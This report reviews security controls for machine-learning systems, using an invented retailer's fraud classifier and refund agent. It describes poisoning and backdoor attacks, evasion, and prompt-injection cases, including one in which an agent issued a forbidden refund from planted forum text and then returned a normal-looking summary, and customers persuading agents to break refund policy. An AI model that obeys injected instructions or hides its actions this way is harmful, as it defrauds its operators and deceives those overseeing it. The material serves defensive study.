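# Security controls for AI systems and the gap between AI developers and security engineers

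## Machine-learning systems, their attackers and the people who secure them

A machine-learning system is software that takes part of its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A developer gathers examples and runs a training program over them to produce a model. The model is a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a card payment or a customer's message, into an output, such as a fraud score or a reply. Like all software, these systems need security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. Passwords, access limits and logs protect a model much as they protect a database. But passwords do little against someone who can influence the examples or the inputs, and so change what the model does without touching any code.

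Researchers have reported for several years that many organisations run machine-learning systems without the security controls they need. A common explanation is a gap between ML developers, who train models or build products on them, and security engineers, who design, install and monitor an organisation's controls. This explanation is plausible but needs checking, because controls can also be missing for reasons unrelated to communication between the two groups.

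Suppose an online retailer's ML developers run two systems. One is a fraud classifier, built in-house, that checks each card payment and blocks those it classifies as fraudulent. The other is a customer-service agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It reads orders and customers' messages, and it can issue refunds. The retailer is invented but ordinary. *How Home Depot, Macy's and Ulta Beauty are Leveraging AI* (Retail TouchPoints, 2026) reports that Home Depot, the American hardware chain, has AI phone agents that can start service requests and help callers complete a purchase. *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reports a security vendor's claim that it found a chain of weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant. The vendor is Rein Security.

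### How developers make a model, and where attacks enter

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a model's life into two stages, training and deployment. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) divides it further, into data collection, dataset construction, training, deployment, and retraining on new data.

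The work starts with data, which for the fraud classifier means past payments that investigators or banks later labelled genuine or fraudulent. At this stage an attacker can poison the model, which means tampering with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. A fraud ring might make hundreds of small, genuine payments in the pattern it means to exploit next month, and the next version of the classifier may learn that the pattern is safe. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar attacks on two systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier. In the other, attackers uploaded near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, so that it would misclassify that family.

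Language models learn from text scraped from the public web, which attackers can tamper with cheaply. One method is to buy web addresses that a published dataset still points to and replace the content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, at about 60 dollars.

In training, a program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs fit the examples. Few retailers train a language model from scratch. The agent's developers take a finished model from a supplier and adapt it by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) or just with written instructions. An attacker can therefore poison a model and offer it to developers as a useful starting point. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such tampering survived the customer's fine-tuning.

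A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who steals it can run the model for free and take their time searching for inputs it handles badly. Kawamoto and colleagues class theft by unauthorised access as a conventional threat, since the thief breaks into a computer just as a thief of customer records would. Attackers can also use model files to break into developers' machines. Some formats hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when a developer loads the file, so a malicious file from a public download site can give an attacker control of the machine.

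Serving means putting the model behind an interface where it answers queries. An attacker who can send queries has several options:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it.
- Model extraction: the attacker sends many queries and builds a copy from the answers. The copy is rarely exact, but it may perform about as well, and attackers can use it to rehearse evasion.
- Leakage of training data: from the model's answers the attacker works out whether a given customer's record was in the training set, or recovers parts of the records themselves.

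Evading a fraud classifier has little in common with the textbook case, in which a researcher adds invisible noise to a photograph. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a payment's features into three groups: those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the fraudster cannot see, such as the card's earlier spending. The detection system combines hand-written rules with a learned classifier, and a payment goes through only if neither flags it. A fraudster has a limited number of stolen cards, and every probe of the system is itself an attempted fraud that may use up a card. However, investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious, so a fraud that evades the system need not also fool a person. Lunghi and colleagues wrote a program that learns by trial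 and reward which values of the controllable features get through, and it was effective against two detection systems on three datasets.

The last stage is the application around the model. The characteristic attack at this stage is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model acts against the intent of its operator or user. It works because the model receives its instructions and its working material in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker does not have to take part in the conversation. In a test on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which lets researchers attack agents under controlled conditions, a user asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to summarise a forum thread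 that contained planted text. The agent refunded a non-refundable gift-card order and then returned a normal-looking summary. The planted text can also be a simple lie in a retailer's records. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket with a comment from the customer saying that a staff member had promised a full refund.

Persistent customers can sometimes talk an AI agent into breaking company policy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a retailer's service desk, where an agent with 33 tools and a written policy dealt with a simulated customer who argued with it. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which the policy forbids without prior approval. Across all scenarios, the failure rates of the six models tested ranged from 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.8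 to 48 percent for Mistral-Large-3. Those figures overstate the number of forbidden actions, because they also count conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but left a legitimate request unfinished. When the customer opened with an unrelated, harmless request, the average failure rate rose by 17 percentage points, to 56 percent.

### Why poisoning surfaces in someone else's department

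Most of these attacks do their damage where they enter. Poisoning can take months, and by then the model has usually changed hands.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data mixed with poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The finished models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to cause this behaviour, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and ordinary evaluation can miss it because standard tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Gibberish is a mild harm, which the team chose because it is easy to measure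 during training. In fine-tuning experiments, the team also planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Cruder poisoning that lowers accuracy across the board is easier to catch because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, it usually shows up in the standard performance figures.

Suppose the retailer's data scientist imports poisoned payment records in March. The classifier passes its accuracy tests in April, and in June an analyst notices a run of disputed payments. The analyst has no access to the training data and may not know that it can be attacked, while the data scientist may never hear about the disputes. The people involved are even further apart with the language model, because different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. Kawamoto and colleagues list twelve assets in a system's life, from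 data sources to outputs, and ask who might supply each one. The answers combine in hundreds of ways, each with a different set of people who could tamper with the system.

### Kinds of control

Security staff sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an attack before it does harm. For example, the payment software can block any refund that does not go back to the original card, regardless of the agent's request. A detective control reveals an attack that is under way or has just happened, such as through an alert when refunds in one hour far exceed the usual number. A corrective control limits the damage and restores normal service. One example is a switch that cuts off the agent's access to its refund tool, combined with a procedure for recovering the money.

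Controls against poisoning can be sorted the same way. Restricting who may edit the training records is preventive, as is checking a downloaded dataset against the cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, that its publisher released. Searching the records for odd clusters is detective. Going back to last month's model is corrective. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

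Controls also differ in how familiar a security engineer will find them. Engineers can restrict access to a weights file in the same way as access to a payroll file. Logging needs some adaptation, since a useful record of an agent includes the text it read and the tools it used as well as the account it ran under. Training a classifier on deliberately altered inputs, so that it resists evasion, is an ML-specific control with no counterpart in other software. Published control catalogues contain all of these controls, but some work better than others. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so defenders adopt many ML-specific measures because they seem to work, and a new attack may undo them. A developer who leaves one out may not know about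 it, or may have read the literature and doubt that it works. Because these measures can fail, Kawamoto and colleagues recommend several layers of controls, so that if the classifier cannot be made fully resistant, the software around it can still restrict what reaches it.

### The people and what they answer for

Job titles vary, and in a small firm one person may hold several. A data scientist chooses the data, tests models, and gets credit for accuracy. An ML engineer turns the chosen model into a service that runs every day, and is responsible for its speed, cost and reliability. An application developer builds the product around the model, which here means the agent's instructions and its refund tool. The developer typically gains most from shipping features on time and resolving customers' problems without a human.

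By contrast, a security engineer succeeds mostly by preventing incidents, which makes that success hard to show. A security operations analyst watches the alerts and decides which are attacks, and must do so quickly while avoiding false alarms. The chief information security officer (CISO) heads the security function and answers to the company's leadership for breaches, audits and the security budget. These incentives can conflict over a single setting. For example, a low cap on automatic refunds makes the security engineer's job easier but worsens the application developer's figures.

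Data scientists and software engineers are also trained differently. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. They note that data scientists learn statistics, algorithms and how to fit a model to a given dataset, whereas software engineers learn to build and run whole systems under competing demands. The makeup of the ML team also varied a good deal. One organisation had a single data scientist in a team of eight, while another bought its model from an outside company and dealt with the suppliers formally and at a distance. The study focused on data scientists and software engineers, and security staff do not appear as a group among its interviewees. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) reviews earlier studies that report similar complaints, including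 one in which Microsoft teams consistently named collaboration as a challenge. Any friction with security engineers may therefore be part of a wider difficulty in fitting model-building into a company.

For the retailer, a list of what needs protecting, from whom, and whose hands are on it would look roughly like this:

| Asset | Likely attackers and their methods | Teams that touch it |
|---|---|---|
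| Payment records used for training | Fraud rings, by poisoning; intruders, by copying customer data | Data scientists, ML engineers, fraud investigators |
| Stored weights of the fraud classifier | Intruders or departing employees, by theft | ML engineers, security engineers |
| The fraud classifier in service | Card fraudsters, by evasion or extraction | ML engineers, fraud investigators, security operations analysts |
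| The supplier's language model and downloaded model files | Attackers upstream, by backdoors or malicious code | The supplier, ML engineers, application developers |
| Orders and messages that the agent reads | Customers and outsiders, by prompt injection | Application developers, customer-service staff |
| The refund tool and its access rights | Dishonest customers, by persuasion or prompt injection | Application developers, payments staff, security engineers |

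### Knowledge, communication and responsibility

If the refund tool goes live without a check on where the money goes, at least three different organisational failures could be to blame.

The gap in knowledge can lie on either side. The developer may never have heard of prompt injection, or the security engineer may not know that an agent can read instructions in a customer's message. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes organisations that adopt AI faster than their security teams can evaluate it, and developers who lack clear guidance on defences. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds that people who do not distinguish ML security from general IT security may trust established measures too much. The difference may begin with how each profession views data. According to Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine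 Learning from Industry and Academia*, security staff think first about who may access data and whether it is intact, while ML staff see it as a resource to analyse. In their survey, a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning was not. However, they surveyed only twelve people, and one of the two ML measures narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (0.056 against 0.05).

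People can also know about security and not use what they know. The software engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) could name common vulnerabilities and describe good practice, so a course on vulnerabilities would have taught them little. Yet they left security out of their first requests to AI coding assistants and expected to catch problems in review.

A communication gap exists when someone in the company knows something but the information does not reach the person who needs it. The retailer's fraud investigators may have dealt with redirected refunds for years without ever meeting the agent's developers. Interview studies describe teams that work in this kind of isolation. Differences in vocabulary can cause misunderstandings even when people do meet. Vassilev and colleagues note that the theft of a model's weights is classed under "privacy" in adversarial machine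 learning, but under "confidentiality" in traditional security taxonomies. A security engineer who hears that the ML team has a privacy problem may well refer them to the legal department instead of treating it as a security problem.

Finally, both sides may have discussed the missing check, with each assuming that the other will build it. This gap in responsibility can exist between companies as well as within one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, whose consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One participant called this "wrong-headed", since nobody expects a system to secure itself, and thought that a developer who also runs the model as a service should count as a deployer. Under the consensus view, the retailer could expect its language-model supplier to build the check on refunds, while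 under the dissenter's view the retailer is responsible for it.

A count of missing controls does not show why they are missing, so these failures call for different evidence. If developers do not know about an attack, teaching them about it should lead them to install the control. If the problem is poor communication, the control should be more common in companies where the two groups work together, even if nobody has taken a course. If nobody is responsible for the control, naming an owner should help when training and meetings have not. It is also possible that everyone knew about the attack, the teams talked and the check had an owner, but management launched without it because it would have delayed the launch by three weeks.

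## What published control catalogues require and whom they make responsible

Deciding that a control is missing requires some idea of which controls a system should have. That idea usually comes from a control catalogue, a published list of measures that a standards body, government agency or industry group recommends. Specialists write these catalogues by pooling their existing beliefs and debating the wording, so a catalogue is evidence of expert judgement. If several catalogues recommend that a retailer log its agent's actions, a lack of logs needs a better explanation than that nobody had thought of logging. Some catalogues also name an owner for each control; without a named owner, two teams can both follow the guidance and still leave the control unbuilt.

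### The main documents and their status in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the only law among the main documents, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It lists poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs crafted to fool a model and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that technical measures should address. The duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. These duties would probably not apply to the retailer anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but exempts detecting financial fraud, and it does not include ordinary customer service.

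ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a European standard on 8 December 2025. It gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Its 13 principles cover everything from design to the disposal of old models, and the provisions under each use "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice.

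The American counterpart is unfinished. NIST, the US standards institute, maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information systems. It plans a series of overlays for AI, each a selection of those controls with notes that fit them to one kind of system. In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive systems, such as fraud classifiers. It planned a full draft by the end of June and final versions of the series in 2027. At the start of December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the outline and an earlier concept paper. The page was last updated in October to change the project's name, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlay for agents is last in the planned order.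 According to NIST, companies will be free to use as much or as little of the overlays as they like.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary, and its current edition dates from March 2025. It lists defences under the attacks they are meant to counter. MITRE ATLAS, which Kawamoto and colleagues credit to Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and others, records the tactics and techniques that attackers use at each stage of real attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on application security, has an AI guide called the AI Exchange and a separate standard for checking AI applications. ETSI cites the AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and ATLAS's list of mitigations under five.

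Two industry groups have published the most recent documents. In July, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) announced the Cloud Security Alliance's update of its catalogue, which has 247 controls in 18 domains. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) in May. This framework deals mainly with ownership, and assigns each component of an AI system to a party that must answer for it.

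The controls in these documents fall into three groups, according to how much a security engineer would have to learn to install them. In 2021, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, similarly separated controls specific to machine learning from general ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* also divides controls into those for AI, those for cloud computing and those that serve both.

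### Ordinary controls for new assets

The first group applies established security practices to new kinds of property. An organisation protects training datasets and weights files by limiting access, keeping passwords and keys out of shared code, and installing updates. ETSI requires companies to keep an inventory of such assets and to develop models in a separate environment. It allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments, which would keep the retailer's payment records off the servers that answer live queries. *Model Lifecycle Management*, a chapter of OWASP's standard for checking AI applications, also calls for isolating training from the models, tools and data sources in live use.

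This group is large. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the methods for managing risk to AI systems as similar to those for any software. The January outline supports this. It works through eleven example controls and assumes that the organisation already has five of them, because they are in NIST's standard set for systems of moderate importance. NIST does not propose to change the requirement itself for any of the eleven. It changes the accompanying explanation and, for vulnerability scanning, also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model. A further 48 candidates range from event logging to automatic voltage control.

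Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* reaches a similar result by starting with the AI controls. It estimates how far SP 800-53 already covers each of the 243 controls in an earlier version of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. The average is 74.4 percent, about four-fifths of the controls score 65 percent or more, and only two score below 40. These are expert estimates and are less precise than the decimal suggests. In the matrix's current version, only 13 of the 247 controls are in the model security domain, although some AI controls, including one against prompt injection, are in other domains.

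If most recommended controls are familiar ones, a retailer that lacks them may have a general security problem, with its web servers patched as badly as its training servers. Or it may patch its web servers promptly but overlook the training servers because the ML team runs them itself. Only the second pattern would suggest a gap between the teams, and counting missing controls in AI systems alone would not show which pattern applies.

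### Ordinary controls that need adapting

Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires, is decades old. Agents make it harder to apply, because one program may read messages, look up orders and move money within a minute. NIST extends the rule to training pipelines, model services and agents, and suggests giving each its own identity. A shared account would need the combined permissions of everything that uses it, and no one could tell from its logs which program had acted.

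Provenance controls show where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it. For software, a company checks a file's hash or digital signature and can also read the source code. ETSI requires whoever releases a model to publish hashes so that recipients can confirm they have the genuine file. A signature adds proof of who released it. But neither reveals a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed the file, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. ETSI therefore also requires records of the data. For public training data, these should include at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text on a certain weekend, the developer can check whether the model was trained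 on it.

A conventional log of the retailer's refund service would hold an account name, an amount and a time. After a prompt injection, it would show only that the agent had made a permitted refund, which is of little help. CoSAI asks for a record of every tool the agent called and the values it used, any reasoning it wrote out, attempts to cross a boundary, and occasions when a person overrode it. These fuller logs create a problem because they contain customers' messages. CoSAI leaves it to the organisation's governance staff to decide how long to keep them and expects the platform provider to supply the settings for deleting them.

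Prompts need the controls that companies already apply to code, because a developer can change what an agent does by editing a sentence in its instructions, without changing the program. *Model Lifecycle Management* calls for companies to keep prompt templates and tool definitions under version control and to require an approved review before any change goes live. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers the prompts built into a system, along with its models and datasets. In a separate provision, it recommends, but does not require, logging changes to the standing instructions.

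Patching is the hardest control to adapt. An engineer can fix a flaw in a web server by installing a patch, but no patch removes prompt injection. ETSI asks for security updates "where possible" and for contingency plans where there are none. A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the organisations that run the system, and they must tell their users. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material, for example by using several models with different permissions. At the retailer, the model that reads customers' messages could run without access to the refund tool. It would fill in a form with an order number and a reason, and a separate component would decide whether to pay. CoSAI adds a way to stop the agent immediately, which companies with highly autonomous agents should test every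 month or after each deployment. None of these measures removes the weakness, so somebody has to monitor it for as long as the agent runs.

### Controls that only machine learning needs

The third group includes training on altered inputs, removing suspicious examples from training data, and searching a finished model for backdoors. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues list training that teaches a model to trust some sources of instructions more than others, filters that remove instructions from third-party text, and detectors for injected commands.

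Some security controls for AI systems overlap with ordinary ones. Limiting how many queries a customer may send is a standard protection against overload, and ETSI also recommends it to slow down model extraction. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that results reveal little about any one person, helps keep models from leaking their training data. SP 800-53 already lists it under the removal of identities from data.

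Catalogues become understandably vague at this point. ETSI requires that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but does not prescribe a method. Elsewhere it accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. An auditor can easily check whether the retailer keeps an inventory, but could hardly pass or fail its fraud classifier on such wording, since no classifier withstands every attack and the standard sets no threshold.

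Vassilev and colleagues explain some of the difficulty. They cite a proof that detecting maliciously altered inputs is, in general, as hard as classifying them correctly, so putting a filter in front of the model does not make the problem easier. Mathematical verification of a model could give guarantees, but such methods are so expensive that other fields mostly use them only where regulators require it. Making a model more resistant to attack can also make it less accurate. The retailer's classifier, for example, might block more genuine payments if it were harder to fool, and the taxonomy leaves each organisation to decide what to accept. A data scientist may therefore leave out such a control because of the expense or the lost accuracy, even if they believe it works.

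### Who the responsible parties are

The documents assign responsibility to organisations far more often than to jobs. ETSI uses five categories and assigns most of the duties to three of them. A "Developer" is any business or individual that creates or adapts a model or system. A "System Operator" puts the system into use and maintains it, and a "Data Custodian" controls data permissions and data integrity. One company can hold all three roles, as the retailer does for its fraud classifier, because it owns the payment records, trains the model and runs it.

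ETSI names the roles to which 12 of its 13 principles mainly apply. It names a single role for only one of these, on documenting data, models and prompts, and two or three roles for each of the others. Individual provisions are often more specific, such as the requirement that System Operators log user and system actions. But when the same company is both Developer and System Operator, a requirement addressed to "Developers and System Operators" doesn't specify which of its staff should do the work.

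ETSI addresses the gap between teams in a few places. Security training must include AI and suit each person's role, and developers must be trained in secure coding and design for AI. If the Data Custodian belongs to the Developer's organisation, it must take part in discussions about what data the system needs. These provisions deal with missing knowledge and communication. They evidently reflect the committee's informed opinion that companies might not do these things unprompted, but they do not measure the problem.

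The Cloud Security Alliance divides the industry differently, into model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers, cloud providers and customers. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines model providers as those that develop, train and distribute models, including fine-tuned ones. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* assigns orchestrated service providers controls against the risks of generative AI. The alliance publishes a separate volume of guidance for each role. This suits an industry of suppliers and buyers, but an engineer at a company with several roles has to read several volumes.

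NIST's outline mostly addresses "the organization". Its monitoring control requires alerts to reach "appropriate personnel", and its threat modelling methods are the same whether the developers work in the same unit, in another part of the company or at an outside vendor. This makes the outline adaptable, and it lets whoever adopts it decide who is responsible. Vassilev and colleagues write for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems, and assign their defences to nobody in particular. The OWASP chapter phrases its requirements as things to verify, which helps testers but does not specify who should build them. ATLAS is organised around the steps of an attacker, so it gives less detail on how defenders should divide the work.

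CoSAI goes furthest, distinguishing the party that is "accountable" for the result from the party that is "responsible" for doing the work. Its central rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, someone uses prompt injection on a customer-service chatbot to obtain personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the company that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could reach.

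The last two duties depend on each other. If the company never decides what the chatbot may access, the application developer has no rule to build into the software.

### The retailer's controls under two documents

The table below lists eight of the retailer's controls and their owners under ETSI's standard and CoSAI's framework. It assumes the retailer fine-tunes its supplier's language model and builds its agent on another company's agent platform.

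| Control | Group | Owner under ETSI | Owner under CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to payment records used for training | Ordinary | The retailer, in all its roles | The retailer is accountable; the cloud provider supplies the access system |
| Patch the software that trains and serves the fraud classifier | Ordinary | The retailer, as Developer and System Operator | The retailer on rented machines; largely the provider on a managed platform |
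| Check that a downloaded model is genuine | Adapted | The supplier publishes hashes; the retailer must authenticate its assets | The supplier signs the model; whoever serves it checks it on loading |
| Log the agent's prompts and tool calls | Adapted | The retailer, as System Operator | The application developer and the agent-platform provider |
| Limit what the refund tool can do | Adapted | The retailer, as Developer and System Operator | The application developer in one place, the agent-platform provider in another |
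| Screen messages for planted instructions | ML-specific | The supplier and the retailer | The supplier for the model's susceptibility; the application developer for input checks |
| Vet the data used to fine-tune the language model | ML-specific | The retailer, because it adapts the model | The supplier is accountable; the application developer does the work |
| Test the fraud classifier against evasion | ML-specific | The retailer, before release and again before deployment | The retailer, as the model's provider |

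The catalogues disagree most clearly about fine-tuning. Under ETSI's definitions, a retailer that adapts a model is a Developer and takes on a Developer's duties. CoSAI's table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for carrying it out. The model provider would then be accountable for the effects of data it may never have seen. Under CoSAI's role descriptions, those who "tune" models are model providers, but the descriptions also include application developers who do light customisation, such as writing prompts. A retailer that fine-tunes a model for its own use falls somewhere between the two.

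The refund tool matters more to the retailer, and CoSAI's framework is inconsistent about who is responsible for its safety. The framework's table on applications makes the application developer accountable for safety systems and secure integration, with the agent-platform provider in support. Its role descriptions give the agent-platform provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around the use of tools, and the application developer a supporting role. At the highest levels of autonomy, which would include an agent that issues refunds alone and leaves only exceptions to staff, the two share accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that exactly one party is accountable. A retailer and its platform supplier could each cite the framework in good faith and conclude that the other should check where refunds go.

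The retailer appears in every row of the ETSI column, so that standard would settle most disputes between the retailer and its suppliers. Neither document settles which team inside the retailer is responsible. CoSAI's "application developer" may be an internal team or an outside contractor, and none of its eight roles is a security engineer. It comes closest to assigning internal teams in a template for a governance committee, which gives the information layer to operations and security staff and the application layer to development staff. Under that template, the refund check belongs to the people who built the agent, even though security engineers may well know more about the danger.

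### Protecting model weights

ETSI covers the protection of model weights in one sentence, which requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. For the developers of the most capable models, proportionate protections must be strong, because the weights are expensive to produce and a thief can use them without the safeguards that the developer applies in its own service.

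To protect a model's weights, a company first counts the copies. Researchers copy weights onto test machines, engineers copy them to servers around the world, and old versions remain in backups. The company then deletes the copies it does not need and moves the rest to a small number of systems with strict access rules and constant monitoring. This reduces the ways attackers can get in and the number of places defenders have to watch.

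The next measure is two-person approval. An employee who needs to read or move the weights submits a request, and a second person must approve it before the system grants access for a limited time. One stolen password or one dishonest employee is then not enough to gain access. This fails if two people collude, or if approvers approve requests without reading them.

Limits on outbound data help protect large models because large files take longer to transfer. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. Over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second, it can be copied out in about 13 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model at ten million bits a second, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which gives monitoring a fair chance of detecting it. Replies to users are mostly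 text and need little capacity, so a cap can leave the service usable, though a busy service would need a higher limit. This control does not help the retailer's fraud classifier, because a 50-megabyte file would transfer in 40 seconds under the same cap.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a conventional computer has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can read them there. Confidential computing greatly reduces this risk by having the processor set aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before any weights arrive, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software inside that area. A separate key service releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches one on an approved list. This does not stop an attacker from copying the model's behaviour through ordinary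 queries, or protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that leaks them. NIST's January outline includes a planned control against the removal of data, which covers both the model and the information about it that leaks through normal use.

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, and a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth. Neither was among the six measures they thought most cost-effective, where a shared hub for guidance and tools ranked first. The paper calls for public funding for protections that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

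*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection against theft, each by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations. A company can use these levels to set a security goal that outsiders can test, at least in principle.

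Frontier developers describe some of the same measures. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, among more than 100 controls. The controls were meant to meet Anthropic's own security standard, which did not aim to stop the most sophisticated attackers. This is the company's own account, and a list of controls does not show which of the attackers RAND describes they would stop.

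### Recommendation and practice

The people who write catalogues often have an interest in what the catalogues recommend. Several contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper recommends more such testing. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with it in mind. CoSAI says one benefit of its framework is an end to finger-pointing during incidents, but offers no measurements from companies that have tried it.

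Agreement among catalogues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on one another. ETSI cites OWASP, ATLAS, ENISA and the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, so a control that appears in all of them may come from a single judgement. That judgement may be much more reliable for access limits and inventories, which have been used for decades, than for defences against evasion or prompt injection, which a new attack can defeat.

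A catalogue also doesn't show what companies have installed. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix comes with a 320-question questionnaire. A company can answer it about itself and submit the answers to a public registry, or go further and hire an outside auditor. If the retailer truthfully answered "yes" to the question about logging, readers would know that it keeps logs of its agent, but not whether anyone in security operations reads them.

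## Experiments on controls for trained models

Experiments measure what a control prevents, how much it reduces accuracy, and how much computation or data it requires. They can therefore show whether weakness or these drawbacks are a good reason to leave the control out. If it works well and its drawbacks are small, its absence needs another explanation.

### Adversarial training

The main defence against evasion is to attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published an early version in 2015. In 2018 Madry and colleagues stated the aim as an optimisation problem:

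min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ b of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part of the formula represents an attacker looking for the change d that does the most damage within the size limit b. The outer part represents the developer adjusting the weights so that even this change does little harm.

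Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large model, so developers approximate it in a few steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary update of the weights. With three steps per update, training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained four image classifiers with three steps per update, three of them for 300 passes through the ImageNet photographs.

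A model can learn to resist only the attack it was trained against. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) therefore recommends testing with several attacks, and the usual choice is AutoAttack, a set of four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures altered by AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from that leaderboard with models not trained to resist attacks. The table gives the most robust model in each of four tests. The last column averages over all the robust models in the test, comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

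| Test and permitted change | Most robust model, ordinary pictures | Most robust model, attacked pictures | Best ordinary model, ordinary pictures | Average loss against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), each colour value by up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length of the change up to 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each colour value by up to 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
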